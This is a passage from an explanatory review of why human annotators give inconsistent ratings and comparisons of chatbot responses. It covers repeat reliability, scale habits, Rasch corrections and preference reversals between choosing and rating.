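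When taste matters more, real differences between people can cause more of the disagreement than random variation does. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers marked 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate. The later items included 80 hidden repeats for each annotator. One annotator gave the same label to 76% of them and the other to 84%, with margins of error of 8 or 9 points. The two annotators agreed with each other on a similar share of all items, 74%, but agreement was easy because most uses annoyed neither of them. They seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, while each was much more consistent about this on the repeats, so their disagreement came mostly from real differences between them.

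Clear criteria may make people more consistent. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (Beckman, Burke and colleagues, 2024), an instructor and four students used a detailed marking guide to score written answers as 0, 1 or 2. Each scored 63 students' answers to four questions, then scored the same answers again ten weeks later. The instructor's two sets of scores agreed at 0.82 (95% interval 0.76 to 0.88) on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. The least consistent student reached 0.57 (0.46 to 0.68). One student agreed more closely with the instructor than with their own earlier scores, although that difference was within the margin of error.

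Even an expert can be inconsistent when the categories are looser. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes one reader who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each a label such as "exchange" or "disruption", then repeated the task twice, with gaps of between five weeks and ten months. Kappa was between 0.47 and 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The reader had devised the labels, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. This is only one person doing an unusual task, but people asked which response is "better overall" are also judging by a loose category.

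Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to learn why people disagree about an item by comparing how consistently they label it with how much they agree with each other. If people repeat their own labels but differ from each other, they presumably hold different opinions. If they also contradict their own earlier labels, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult. To test this, two researchers read the items and classified them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications bore no clear relation to either kind of agreement, and on some tasks the two researchers hardly agreed with each other. Repeated judgements therefore measure how inconsistent people are, but this experiment gives little reason to think anyone can identify the cause by reading the item.

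### Memory, fatigue and inattention

All these calculations assume that the second verdict is independent of the first. An annotator who remembers their first answer may simply repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. If annotators repeated 20% of their answers from memory, an observed match rate of 74% would mean that only about 68% of their fresh judgements matched.

Abercrombie and colleagues found two earlier studies that varied the time between judgements. In one, people matched words between a text and its translation, and their consistency fell steadily as the gap grew from one week to a month. In the other, people gave ratings on a scale, and consistency fell as the gap grew from a few minutes to a few days. Either fading memory or a gradual change in the annotators' standards could explain both results. Waiting longer reduces the effect of memory but leaves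 more time for opinions to change, so no choice of interval isolates random error. Consistency can still be high after a long gap. Beckman and colleagues mention an experienced grader who rescored answers after seven years and reached a weighted kappa of 0.88.

Repeating judgements also makes the job longer. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, warns that this can increase carelessness, distraction and the tendency to relax standards when tired. In the drift-diffusion model, a tired annotator might take in less from each reading, which lowers the drift, or settle for weaker evidence, which lowers the threshold. If a fresh annotator picks the better response 88% of the time, halving either the drift or the threshold reduces this to 73%, but halving the drift makes decisions take 21% longer, while halving the threshold makes them take 70% less time. Timing could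 therefore show whether annotators are struggling or rushing, if researchers allow for how long each response takes to read.

Inattention can cause reversals even when one response is clearly better, a case where both models predict almost none. If an annotator clicks at random on 10% of judgements, they will pick an obviously better response 95% of the time, and two of their verdicts on the same pair will match about 90% of the time. Reversals on easy pairs are therefore a better sign of inattention than reversals on close pairs.

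In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants failed to repeat 26% of their strong preferences. If inattention alone explained this, almost a third of the verdicts would have to be random, which seems too many. More likely, the "much better" rating is noisy, and some people who chose it had only a mild preference.

Fatigue and practice can also shift judgements in one direction. One of the two annotators in Zamaraeva and colleagues' study reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase while working. Among uses in papers from 2026, this annotator found 11.5% annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a set labelled later, while the other annotator's rate fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. Both saw the items in random order, so a drift in standards would affect all sources about equally within a set. If an annotator instead judged all of one model's responses in the morning and all of another's in the afternoon,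 drift could be mistaken for a difference between the models.

Amidei proposes a check that avoids repetition. Annotators compare three responses in every possible pair, and the researcher counts how often their choices form a cycle. But when ties aren't allowed, even random choices form a cycle only a quarter of the time, so the count does little to distinguish good annotators from careless ones. Amidei adds that the check works poorly for broad criteria such as overall quality. Most chatbot comparisons use such criteria, so repeating pairs is the better test despite its problems.

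### Changing an answer on purpose

Some economists argue that people vary their choices deliberately. Someone who likes two options almost equally loses little by switching between them, and may prefer to spread the risk of choosing badly. In an experiment Agranov and Ortoleva published in 2017, people faced the same choice several times in a row and knew in advance that it would repeat. They could hardly have forgotten their previous answer or misread the question, yet a large majority still varied their choices, and some paid for a coin flip to decide for them.

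Annotators have less reason to spread their risks, because they don't have to live with the response they choose. However, an annotator who sees no difference but must pick a winner may alternate to seem fair, or pick at random. Picking at random gives the same data as a noisy impression, but alternating doesn't. *A reinforcement learning diffusion decision model for value-based decisions* notes that the standard drift-diffusion model assumes repeated choices are independent. If one person has a stable preference and gives independent verdicts, those verdicts match at least half the time, so a match rate reliably below 50% on close pairs would point to deliberate alternation.

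*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found a 59% match rate for slight preferences, but the 95% interval, about 41% to 75%, is too wide to settle the question. Alternation is also unlikely to explain changes after two weeks among 200 items, because people would have to remember their first choices. It is more plausible when the same pair returns within minutes.

This distinction matters for training when one response is only slightly better than the other. If noise is the only problem, an annotator may choose the better response 55% of the time, and enough repeated judgements will reveal the difference. If annotators deliberately split their choices evenly whenever two responses seem close, more data of the same kind will not reveal it. An annotator may also have no view about the responses. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in one dataset was rated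 across the entire scale, and suggests using repeated judgements to find items on which annotators have no view.

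## How people turn an impression into a number

An annotator who compares two responses can stop as soon as one seems better. An annotator who rates a response must also choose a number for their impression, and two people with the same impression can choose different numbers. *Certainty in Categorical Judgment of Size*, a study of how people judge the size of objects on a screen, splits a rating into two steps. The first turns what a person perceives into a private sense of magnitude, with some random error. The second turns that magnitude into one of the available categories, and is affected by personal habits and the limits of the scale.

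Suppose Ana rates response B, the friendly explanation of stale bread that contains a mistake, from 1 to 7. She finds it pleasant but not quite reliable. To score it, she needs a standard for comparison, such as a typical chatbot answer or the best one she has seen. If B seems somewhat better than that standard, she has to decide how high a score it should get. Say she settles on about 5.4. The form accepts only whole numbers, so she enters 5. Her choice of standard, how she uses the scale, and the rounding can each change the score without changing what she thinks of B.

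### What annotators measure a response against

Rating scales often leave the meaning of each score vague. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed scores that OpenAI collected to compare systems for summarising news articles. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 1 to 7. For overall quality, the instructions described only a 1 (terrible), a 4 (okay) and a 7 (excellent), so raters had to decide for themselves how a 5 differed from a 6.

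Without clear anchors, people tend to judge an item against the others they have seen. In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that they compromise between two ways of doing this. They consider where the item falls between the worst and the best, and also how many of the other items it beats. His range-frequency theory combines the two:

$$J = w\,\frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}} + (1-w)\,\frac{i-1}{N-1}$$

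S is the quality of the response, and the first fraction is its place in the range between the worst and best responses. The second fraction is its place in the rank order, where i is its rank counting up from the worst and N is the number of responses. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the range matters. The judgement J also runs from 0 to 1, and the person converts it to the form's rating scale.

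Take a response of quality 60 on some underlying 100-point measure, and let w be 0.5.

| Qualities of the five responses | Place in the range | Place in the rank order | J | On a 1–7 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, **60**, 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 4.75, rounds to 5 |
| 20, **60**, 80, 90, 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 3.25, rounds to 3 |

The response is halfway between the worst and the best in both sets, but it gets a 5 when it is better than three of the others and a 3 when it is better than only one. Context can even give a better response a lower rating than a worse one. If the middle response in the second set had a quality of 70 instead of 80, it would score about 4.4 and get a 4, while the response of quality 60 gets a 5 in the weaker set. So if Ana rates only a weak model's responses and Ben only a strong model's, their scores may hide much of the difference between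 the models.

In *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, Tripp and Brown (2016) tested the theory with payments. Forty students turned over cards that paid them credits and rated their satisfaction with each of 69 payments on a scale from 1 to 7. Everyone received 966 credits in total. One group got mostly payments near the top of its range and a few small ones, while the other got mostly small payments and a few large ones. The average rating was 4.49 in the first group and 3.77 in the second. Rank alone can't explain the gap, because ranks scaled from 0 to 1 average 0.5 in both groups. The range part of the formula does predict higher ratings in the first group, because most of its payments were high in the range.

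By the same reasoning, a chatbot that is usually good and occasionally terrible should get higher average ratings than one that is usually mediocre and occasionally brilliant, even if their average quality is equal. This prediction applies only if a separate group of annotators rates each chatbot and has no outside standard to compare it with. The finding about payments may also not carry over to chatbots, because a small payment among large ones may really be more disappointing. In that case, the context changed how people felt as well as the number they gave.

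Not everyone follows the formula. Tripp and Brown analysed the ratings of 37 students and found that the full formula fitted 21 of them best, a version using only the range fitted eight best, and a version using only rank fitted the other eight best. In a separate comparison with a simpler theory, in which people compare each payment with the average, Parducci's formula fitted 21 students better and the simpler theory fitted 16 better. Researchers have also used the formula to study judgements that don't involve payments. *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* applies it to students' satisfaction with their universities, including how long they wait for feedback.

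### Personal habits with the scale

People use numbers differently even when they share a standard. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe two common patterns. Severe raters give lower scores than other people regardless of quality, and lenient raters give higher ones. Separately, some raters keep to the middle of the scale and others favour its ends.

Survey researchers call stable habits like these "response styles". Another is a tendency to agree with whatever a statement proposes. The psychologist Jon Krosnick argued in 1991 that many such patterns come from saving effort, as when someone gives many items in a row nearly the same score. If so, they should be more common when a task is difficult or the person has little motivation. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) compare response styles to differences between annotators that persist across tasks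 and occasions. They distinguish these differences from temporary lapses caused by tiredness or distraction.

In the next example, Ana is lenient and Ben is severe. One model wrote responses P and Q, and another wrote R and S.

| Response | Written by | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | First model | 7 | 5 |
| Q | First model | 6 | 3 |
| R | Second model | 5 | 2 |
| S | Second model | 4 | 1 |

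Ana and Ben rank the responses in the same order, so they would agree on every comparison. But they never give the same score, so a researcher who counted matching scores would find no agreement. If both rate every response, the first model averages 5.25 and the second averages 3. If Ben rates only the first model's responses and Ana only the second's, the first model averages 4 and the second averages 4.5, so the worse model scores higher.

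Leniency could therefore have caused some of the reversals that Bansal and colleagues found, since different people sometimes rated the two responses in a pair. When one person rates both by the same standard, leniency or severity can turn a preference into a tie but can't reverse it, because the preferred response still scores at least as high as the other. If someone's ratings contradict their own choice, the cause must be something else, such as random variation or a change of standard.

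In Zhao and colleagues' study, 15 experts on Chinese painting rated paintings from 1 to 5, and their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. The researchers had tried to prevent such differences with a scoring guide that described all five levels. The experts also looked at reference paintings for the levels before rating, and could return to them at any time. Different experts rated different genres, so some of the spread may come from the paintings, but the genres would have to differ enormously in quality to explain a range from 10% to 81%.

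Leniency doesn't explain why these experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when scoring them. Zhao and colleagues also converted each expert's scores into preferences, which cancels leniency because the same expert scored both paintings. All five experts' converted preferences matched on 28.7% of pairs, compared with 42.4% when they compared the paintings directly. That gap must come from other sources, including noisier ratings and ties.

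### Ties and ceilings

Coarse categories produce ties even when a person clearly prefers one response. Suppose a person's impressions of two responses are 0.8 points apart, and the person rounds each impression to a whole number. If the impressions are equally likely to fall anywhere relative to the rounding boundaries, the two responses get the same rating 20% of the time. If the impressions are 0.3 points apart, this happens 70% of the time.

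Keeping to the middle of the scale makes ties even more common. If Ana spreads her impressions from 1 to 7 and Ben squeezes the same impressions between 3 and 5, a gap of 0.8 points for Ana is only 0.27 points for Ben. After rounding to whole numbers, Ana gives both items the same score in 20% of such pairs, and Ben does so in 73%.

Finer scales reduce these ties, but they don't help when a response already deserves the top score, because a better response can't score any higher. Most of OpenAI's raters seldom used the low scores and gave many 7s, the top score, especially for accuracy and coherence. When two of them scored the accuracy of the same summary, their scores matched 68.5% of the time, but their weighted kappa was only 0.50. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low kappa to the many high scores. When most scores are 7s, many matches would happen by chance, and kappa discounts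 those matches.

This problem grows as models improve, because more answers get the top rating and the scale has little room left to separate strong models. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, had crowd workers judge whether answers to questions about news articles were complete or were missing minor, major or all relevant information. The workers chose "complete" for 33% of answers from an early GPT-3 model, 81% of those from GPT-4 and 70% of those from human experts.

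Adding categories helps only if people can use them in order. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, describe a dataset in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about hateful content in 50,070 social media comments. A question about genocide had five answer options, but the dataset's creators reduced them to two because people weren't using the five as an ordered scale. On a working scale, each step up should take a stronger impression than the last. When two steps are out of order, the category between them is never the most likely answer, however strong or weak the impression.

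Raters can agree well on a question even when the steps between its answer categories are out of order. This happened with a question about violence that Sachdeva and Boudol had nine AI models answer. The models scored 0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that, like kappa, corrects for chance.

### Correcting the scores

Researchers can try to remove a person's scoring habits from the scores afterwards. Whether they should depends on the kind of task. Chew and colleagues distinguish tasks with one true answer for everyone from tasks where each annotator may have their own. A stable personal tendency is an error when annotators judge whether a summary contains a made-up fact, but it may be the opinion the developer wanted to collect when they judge whether an answer is too blunt.

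The simplest correction is to standardise the scores by subtracting each person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. In the example, P becomes 1.34 for Ana and 1.52 for Ben, and S becomes −1.34 and −1.18, so most of their apparent disagreement disappears. But this assumes that everyone rated equally good responses. If Ben rates only P and Q while Ana rates only R and S, standardising gives each person's favourite a 1 and the other response a −1, so the two models tie despite the real difference between them. Standardising also treats a low average as a scoring habit. If Ben's scores are low because he checks facts and finds errors that Ana misses, or because he dislikes a chatty tone that all the responses share, standardising removes that information too.

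Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested a more cautious correction on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. For each of 1,394 people, Raj fitted a straight line

$$s = \alpha r + \beta$$

where s is the person's score and r is the reward from a model trained on everyone's preferences. The offset β captures leniency, and the slope α measures how many points the person adds for each extra unit of reward. Since most people gave too few scores for a reliable line, the method pulls each estimate towards the group average. The weight on a person's own estimate is

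$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

where τ² measures how much people really differ and V is the uncertainty about that person. When the two are equal, the result lies halfway between the person's own estimate and the average.

This reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.6%, compared with using one line for everyone. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, compared with 0.7% for adjusting only the slopes, so leniency mattered far more than how widely people spread their scores. The correction made predictions worse for 28% of people. It also left the predicted winner of every pair unchanged, because a line with a positive slope keeps responses in the same order, so it doesn't directly help a developer who only needs to know which of two responses a person prefers.

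The slopes are harder to interpret than the offsets. Someone with a flat slope may use only a narrow part of the scale, or may have unusual tastes, so that their scores hardly depend on what most people like. Raj found that the differences in slope in PRISM came mostly from differences in values. Pulling slopes towards the average therefore shrinks some real differences of opinion, especially for people who gave few ratings. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority groups separately.

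Educational testing has a more elaborate method, the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates quality and severity together. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted it to eight people's ratings of 1,600 machine-written summaries on four qualities, such as coherence. The formula gives the odds of each score against the one below it:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{score } c+1)}{P(\text{score } c)} = \theta - \rho - \delta - \tau_c$$

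Here θ is the summary's quality, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion being rated, and τ_c is the difficulty of the step from score c to the next.

Suppose a 5-point scale has steps at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and δ is 0. A rater of severity 0 then gives a summary of quality 1 an average score of 3.9, while a rater of severity 1 gives it 3.0. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also let the steps differ between raters, so that the model can represent a rater's preference for middle scores. If the steps are twice as far apart, the chance that the rater of severity 0 gives this summary a 1 or a 5 falls from 26% to 6%.

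Raters also have to overlap, because the formula contains only the difference between quality and severity. If nobody else rated Ben's responses, raising both his severity and the quality of those responses by 1 leaves every prediction the same, so we can't tell whether he is a severe rater or was given worse responses. We can compare his severity with another rater's only if the two rated some of the same responses or are linked through a chain of raters who did. Having several people rate each response isn't enough if the raters are split into groups with no responses in common.

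A correction of this kind changed the ranking of OpenAI's summarisers. On raw averages, a model called T5 ranked first among the systems. After Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish adjusted for the raters, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. At least one of the two had drawn severe raters, including one who kept to the middle of the scale. However, the researchers fitted the statistical model separately for each system and couldn't estimate a version with a term for every system, so the adjusted scores may not have the same zero point. The new ranking shows that the method matters, but it is weak evidence about which summariser was best.

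The basic Rasch model gives each rater one severity for everything they rate. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that this may be unrealistic when a rater is biased about only some of the people or things they rate, or changes over a series of ratings. If Ben is hard only on medical answers, correcting for a single severity raises his scores for poems too and still leaves his medical scores too low. He may also be the only annotator who knows medicine. Ratings that repeatedly differ from the model's predictions for one kind of response are a reason to look for such a difference of opinion. Sachdeva and Boudol describe it as a principle of Rasch measurement that researchers should treat a poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the concept, rather than simply adjust the model until it fits.

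Another approach is to tie everyone's scores to shared examples. This relies on people accepting the examples' scores and being able to apply them to new cases. Zhao and colleagues' experts had reference paintings but still used the scale very differently. The researchers then picked, for each genre and quality, up to six paintings on which the experts' scores differed least, and used these as anchors to place rankings from the comparisons on the 1–5 scale. With the anchors, two methods of computing the final scores differed by 0.16 points on average, down from 0.28 without them. The drawback is that consensus defines the scale, so an expert who would have scored the anchor paintings differently is overruled.

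Shared questions can serve as anchors too. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rank the documents found for each search query and then answer five yes/no questions about every document, such as whether it was on topic and whether it covered the topic in depth. The rankings separated similar documents but couldn't be compared across queries, so the answers were used to put them on a common scale. The correlation between a query's average score and the average grade from human annotators rose from 0.54 to 0.80. The method works only if a "yes" means the same thing for every query.

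Written explanations can show whether two people who chose different labels had the same complaint. In Wadhwa and colleagues' data, some workers pointed to the same missing sentences but disagreed about whether the omission was minor or major. The researchers gave GPT-4 each label and explanation, with a guide to how many points to deduct for each kind of omission, and asked it for a score from 0 to 100. Three experts applied the same guide to 145 judgements. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average by 8.1 points, compared with 10.1 for a fixed conversion of the labels into 100, 70, 30 and 0.

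Most of that gain didn't require reading each explanation, since replacing each label with the average of GPT-4's scores for that label reduced the error to 8.4. The method also assumes that there is a correct answer about what is missing, and that the guide assigns the right penalty to each omission. If one worker thinks a missing detail ruins the answer and another thinks it trivial, applying the same penalty removes their disagreement from the scores.

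Agreement between the workers hardly changed after rescaling, with a rank correlation of about 0.33 before and 0.32 after. Rescaling had little room to change the result, because the researchers left "complete" at 100 and "missing all" at 0, and those made up 85% of the labels. The small change therefore doesn't show that the workers disagreed mainly about substance rather than the labels.

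## Why a response can win a comparison and lose on ratings

If Ana kept rating friendly, slightly wrong responses higher but rejecting them in comparisons, the likely cause would be the form of the question. Random variation and her scoring habits would not explain the pattern. She might give more weight to style when scoring and to accuracy when choosing. Psychologists found this kind of effect around 1970, when they asked people to choose between gambles and also to put a price on each one.

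### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes a study that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One pair of bets, with chips worth 25 cents each, looked like this:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 5 chips | +9 chips |

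Each person chose one of the two bets and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each. People chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% set a higher price on the long shot. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, the share was almost the same, at 87%, so people's choices barely predicted which bet they priced higher.

Very noisy choices could produce an even split like this one, but random error can't move a majority from one side to the other. In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky presented twelve pairs of bets to 200 students, who chose the safer bet 76% of the time but priced it higher only 37% of the time.

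Economists were sceptical of these findings, and in 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier studies. They designed new experiments to remove these flaws, but the reversals remained. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. An annotator who judges each response once has no such chance to notice a conflict and correct it.

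A reversal could arise because a person's choices are circular, in which case no set of prices could match them, or because the prices don't match the choices. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) separated the two explanations by also having people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $7. They then choose between each bet and $5. If their choices match their prices, they will take the long shot over $5, and $5 over the safer bet. Since they also took the safer bet over the long shot, their choices form a cycle. If they instead take $5 over the long shot, they have overpriced the long shot, and if they take the safer bet over $5, they have underpriced the safer bet.

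According to Slovic, only about 10% of the reversals involved circular choices. The other 90% came from the change of method, with overpriced long shots alone accounting for nearly two thirds of all reversals. Later experiments with delayed payments found more circular choices, so the exact split is open to dispute. The long shots were also overpriced only relative to people's choices, and Slovic points out that this doesn't mean the choices were their true preferences and the prices were mistakes. The same caution applies when a comparison contradicts a rating.

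### How a change of weights reverses a preference

If each method produces a consistent order but the orders differ, the simplest explanation is that people weigh the same qualities differently. Suppose Ana judges responses on accuracy and style, each out of 10, and combines them like this:

$$\text{value} = w \times \text{accuracy} + (1-w) \times \text{style}$$

The weight w is between 0 and 1. Response A, the short correct explanation of stale bread, gets 9 for accuracy and 4 for style. Response B, the friendly one with the mistake, gets 5 and 9.

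| | Accuracy | Style | Value if w = 0.4 | Value if w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 9 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Response B | 5 | 9 | 7.4 | 6.2 |

If Ana uses a weight of 0.4 when she rates and 0.7 when she compares, she rates B higher but chooses A. She sees the same qualities both times and makes no random errors. If the resulting values of A and B are the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, A wins 79% of comparisons at a weight of 0.7 and would win only 20% at 0.4. Collecting more ratings and comparisons would only make the conflict clearer.

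The preference switches where A's advantage in accuracy exactly offsets B's advantage in style:

$$w^* = \frac{\text{difference in style}}{\text{difference in style} + \text{difference in accuracy}}$$

Here that is 5/(5 + 4), or about 0.56. A change of method reverses the preference only if it moves w past this point.

Researchers can distinguish a change of weights from random error in two ways. First, if one response is better on both qualities, it wins at every value of w, so changing the weights can reverse a preference only when each response has an advantage. Second, the reversals should run in one direction. If comparing raises the weight on accuracy, then in any reversal the more accurate response should win the comparison and lose on ratings. Random error would produce reversals in both directions, sometimes when one response is better on both qualities.

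Slovic and colleagues report that a similar formula fitted the gambling data well, with the chance of winning and the size of the prize as the two qualities. They estimated the weights separately for each of 179 people, and nearly nine in ten gave the prize more weight when pricing bets than when choosing between them. The formula doesn't explain why the weights change. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, which lead to different predictions for chatbot responses.

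### Qualities that match the answer scale

One explanation for why people overprice long shots is compatibility, the idea that people give more weight to a quality when it is expressed in the same terms as their answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so people focus more on the prize when they set a price.

Slovic and colleagues first tested the idea on predictions rather than preferences. They told 77 students the previous year's market value in dollars and the current profit rank of each of twelve companies. Half the students predicted each company's new market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank by market value. Students who answered in dollars gave the dollar figure 64% of the weight, while those who answered in ranks gave it 32%. The students may have started from the number in the same units as their answer and adjusted it too little. But a smaller effect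 appeared even when people didn't have to produce a number. Another group saw pairs of students, one with a better grade in one course and the other with a better class rank in a second course. When asked who would get the higher grade in history, they picked the student with the better grade 56% of the time, compared with 49% when asked who would get the higher rank.

Compatibility also implies that reversals should be rarer when the prizes aren't money. In an experiment with 248 students, three pairs of bets had cash prizes and three had prizes such as cinema passes, a restaurant dinner or a trip to Hawaii. The reversal rate was 41% for cash and 24% for the other prizes. Students chose the safer bet about equally often for cash (63%) and other prizes (66%). The rates differed mainly because students priced the safer bet higher only 33% of the time for cash prizes, compared with 54% for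 the others.

Another of their experiments suggests that ratings behave differently from prices. They had 169 students choose between payments such as $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, and also price each payment. In 52% of cases, students chose the earlier payment but put a higher price on the later one. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 184 new students, who rated the attractiveness of each payment from 0 to 20 instead of pricing it. These students scored one payment at a time, much as annotators do, but only 11% of the response patterns were reversals. So moving from a choice to a separate score isn't enough to reverse many preferences.

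For chatbot responses, compatibility therefore predicts little difference between a comparison and an ordinary 1–7 rating, because no quality of a response is measured in points out of seven. Compatibility could matter if annotators also saw a number, such as the percentage of tests a program had passed, and had to give a percentage score. The wording of the question could have a similar effect. For comparisons, Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for the "preferred (least wrong)" response, while their rating prompt defined a 7 as a response that couldn't be better. Both prompts listed the same criteria, but the comparison prompt may have drawn more attention to errors.

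### The most important quality

When people have to choose, they tend to favour the option that is better on the quality they consider most important. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) compared choosing with matching, in which a person fills in a missing number to make two options equally good. Slovic describes one problem from this research, in which 67% of people chose a road safety programme that would save more lives than the alternative, but at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same problem with one of the numbers missing. If the missing number was the $55 million cost of the programme that saved more lives, an answer below $55 million implied that the person would reject that programme at its real cost. Only 4% of the answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

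This is the prominence effect. The usual explanation is that people tend to choose whichever option is better on the most important quality, because that rule is easy to apply and to defend to others. Matching doesn't allow this shortcut, because a person has to decide how much money a life saved is worth.

Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, asked people about pairs of options that differed in two ways, such as price and quality. The more important quality counted most when people chose an option or said how strongly they preferred it. It counted least when they adjusted one option to be as good as the other or gave a money value, and ratings fell in between. In decisions without risk, this prominence effect was much stronger than scale compatibility. Judging chatbot responses involves no gamble, so prominence is probably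 more relevant there. The result for strength of preference suggests that comparisons on a graded scale, from "slightly better" to "much better", should behave like plain choices.

Another explanation, from *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences*, is that people give the main quality more weight when their goal is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal. An annotator who must pick a winner, or who sees a tie option marked "Use Sparingly", is trying to tell the responses apart. Someone rating a single response has neither goal, which would fit with ratings giving the main quality an intermediate weight.

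The quality that matters most to annotators depends on the prompt. If it is accuracy, comparisons should favour accurate responses more than ratings do. But someone judging replies to a message about a bereavement may care most about warmth, and then comparisons should favour the warmer reply more than ratings do. Researchers who pool all prompts and look for a single shift towards accuracy could miss both effects.

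### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

Comparisons also differ from ordinary ratings in what the annotator can see. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) distinguish joint evaluation, in which people see the options together, from separate evaluation, in which they see one at a time. In one of the experiments they review, students imagined hiring a programmer to use a computer language called KY and stated the salary they would pay. Some students saw two candidates and others saw only one of them. Grades at the students' university went up to 5.

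| Candidate | KY programs written | Average grade | Salary, seen together | Salary, seen alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More experienced | 70 | 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Better grades | 10 | 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

Hsee and colleagues explain this reversal by what they call evaluability. The students knew that 4.9 was an excellent grade, but had little idea whether 10 programs was a lot. Those who had seen one candidate rated how clear an idea they had of each quality on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for experience. So they relied mainly on grades, while the students who saw both candidates could tell that one had written seven times as many programs as the other. Compatibility can't explain the reversal, because everyone answered in dollars.

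In another experiment, the reversal disappeared when the researchers told students what range of distortion was normal. They asked 202 students what they would pay for two CD changers, one that held 5 discs with a distortion of 0.003% and one that held 20 discs with a distortion of 0.01%. All the students knew that lower distortion meant better sound. Those who saw one machine offered less for the better-sounding one, $212 against $256, while those who saw both offered more for it, $228 against $204. But when the researchers added that most models had a distortion between 0.002% and 0.012%, students offered more for the better-sounding machine either way: $222 against $177 when they saw one, and $222 against $186 when they saw both. Students needed either a second machine or the range to judge whether a distortion figure was good.

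This suggests that a factual error in a chatbot response may matter only when a correct answer is beside it. Ana may read B's claim that bread goes stale only by drying, find it plausible and move on. If she also sees A, the conflict between the two explanations gives her a reason to check. Suppose her weight on accuracy is always 0.6, but she gives B an 8 for accuracy when she reads it alone and a 5 when she reads it next to A. Alone, B scores 8.4 and A scores 7.0. Side by side, B drops to 6.6 and loses. A change in w could cause the same reversal, so we can't tell from verdicts alone whether her weight or her accuracy score changed.

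These experiments didn't test missed errors, since the students could see every figure and just didn't know how good it was. Ana can tell from the second response that at least one explanation is wrong or incomplete, but not which one. If she can't check, she may believe whichever sounds more confident.

Completeness is closer to what Hsee and colleagues studied. In another experiment they describe, students priced two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other had 10,000 entries and looked new. Students who saw only one dictionary put a higher price on the new-looking one, while those who saw both put a higher price on the larger one. Similarly, someone who reads a single response may not notice what it leaves out, but will notice bad grammar or a sentence that stops halfway. A thorough response with a visible blemish should do better in comparisons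 than in ratings, and a short, tidy response should do better in ratings than in comparisons.

Style is usually easy to judge in a single response, so it should count for relatively less when people see a second one. Hsee and colleagues mention studies in which students rated polished lecturers with little to teach above duller lecturers who covered the material in depth. The education researcher Herbert Marsh predicted that students who could compare the lectures would pay more attention to content.

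Comparing two options side by side can lead to a worse judgement than seeing one alone. Hsee and colleagues imagine a shopper who compares two loudspeakers and buys the uglier one because it sounds slightly better. At home, without the other speaker to compare, the shopper no longer notices the better sound but sees the ugly speaker every day. Most chatbot users also see only one response, so the small differences that decide a comparison may matter little to them, and a separate rating may better reflect their experience. Factual errors are an exception, because they can harm people who never notice them.

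### Annotators' own explanations

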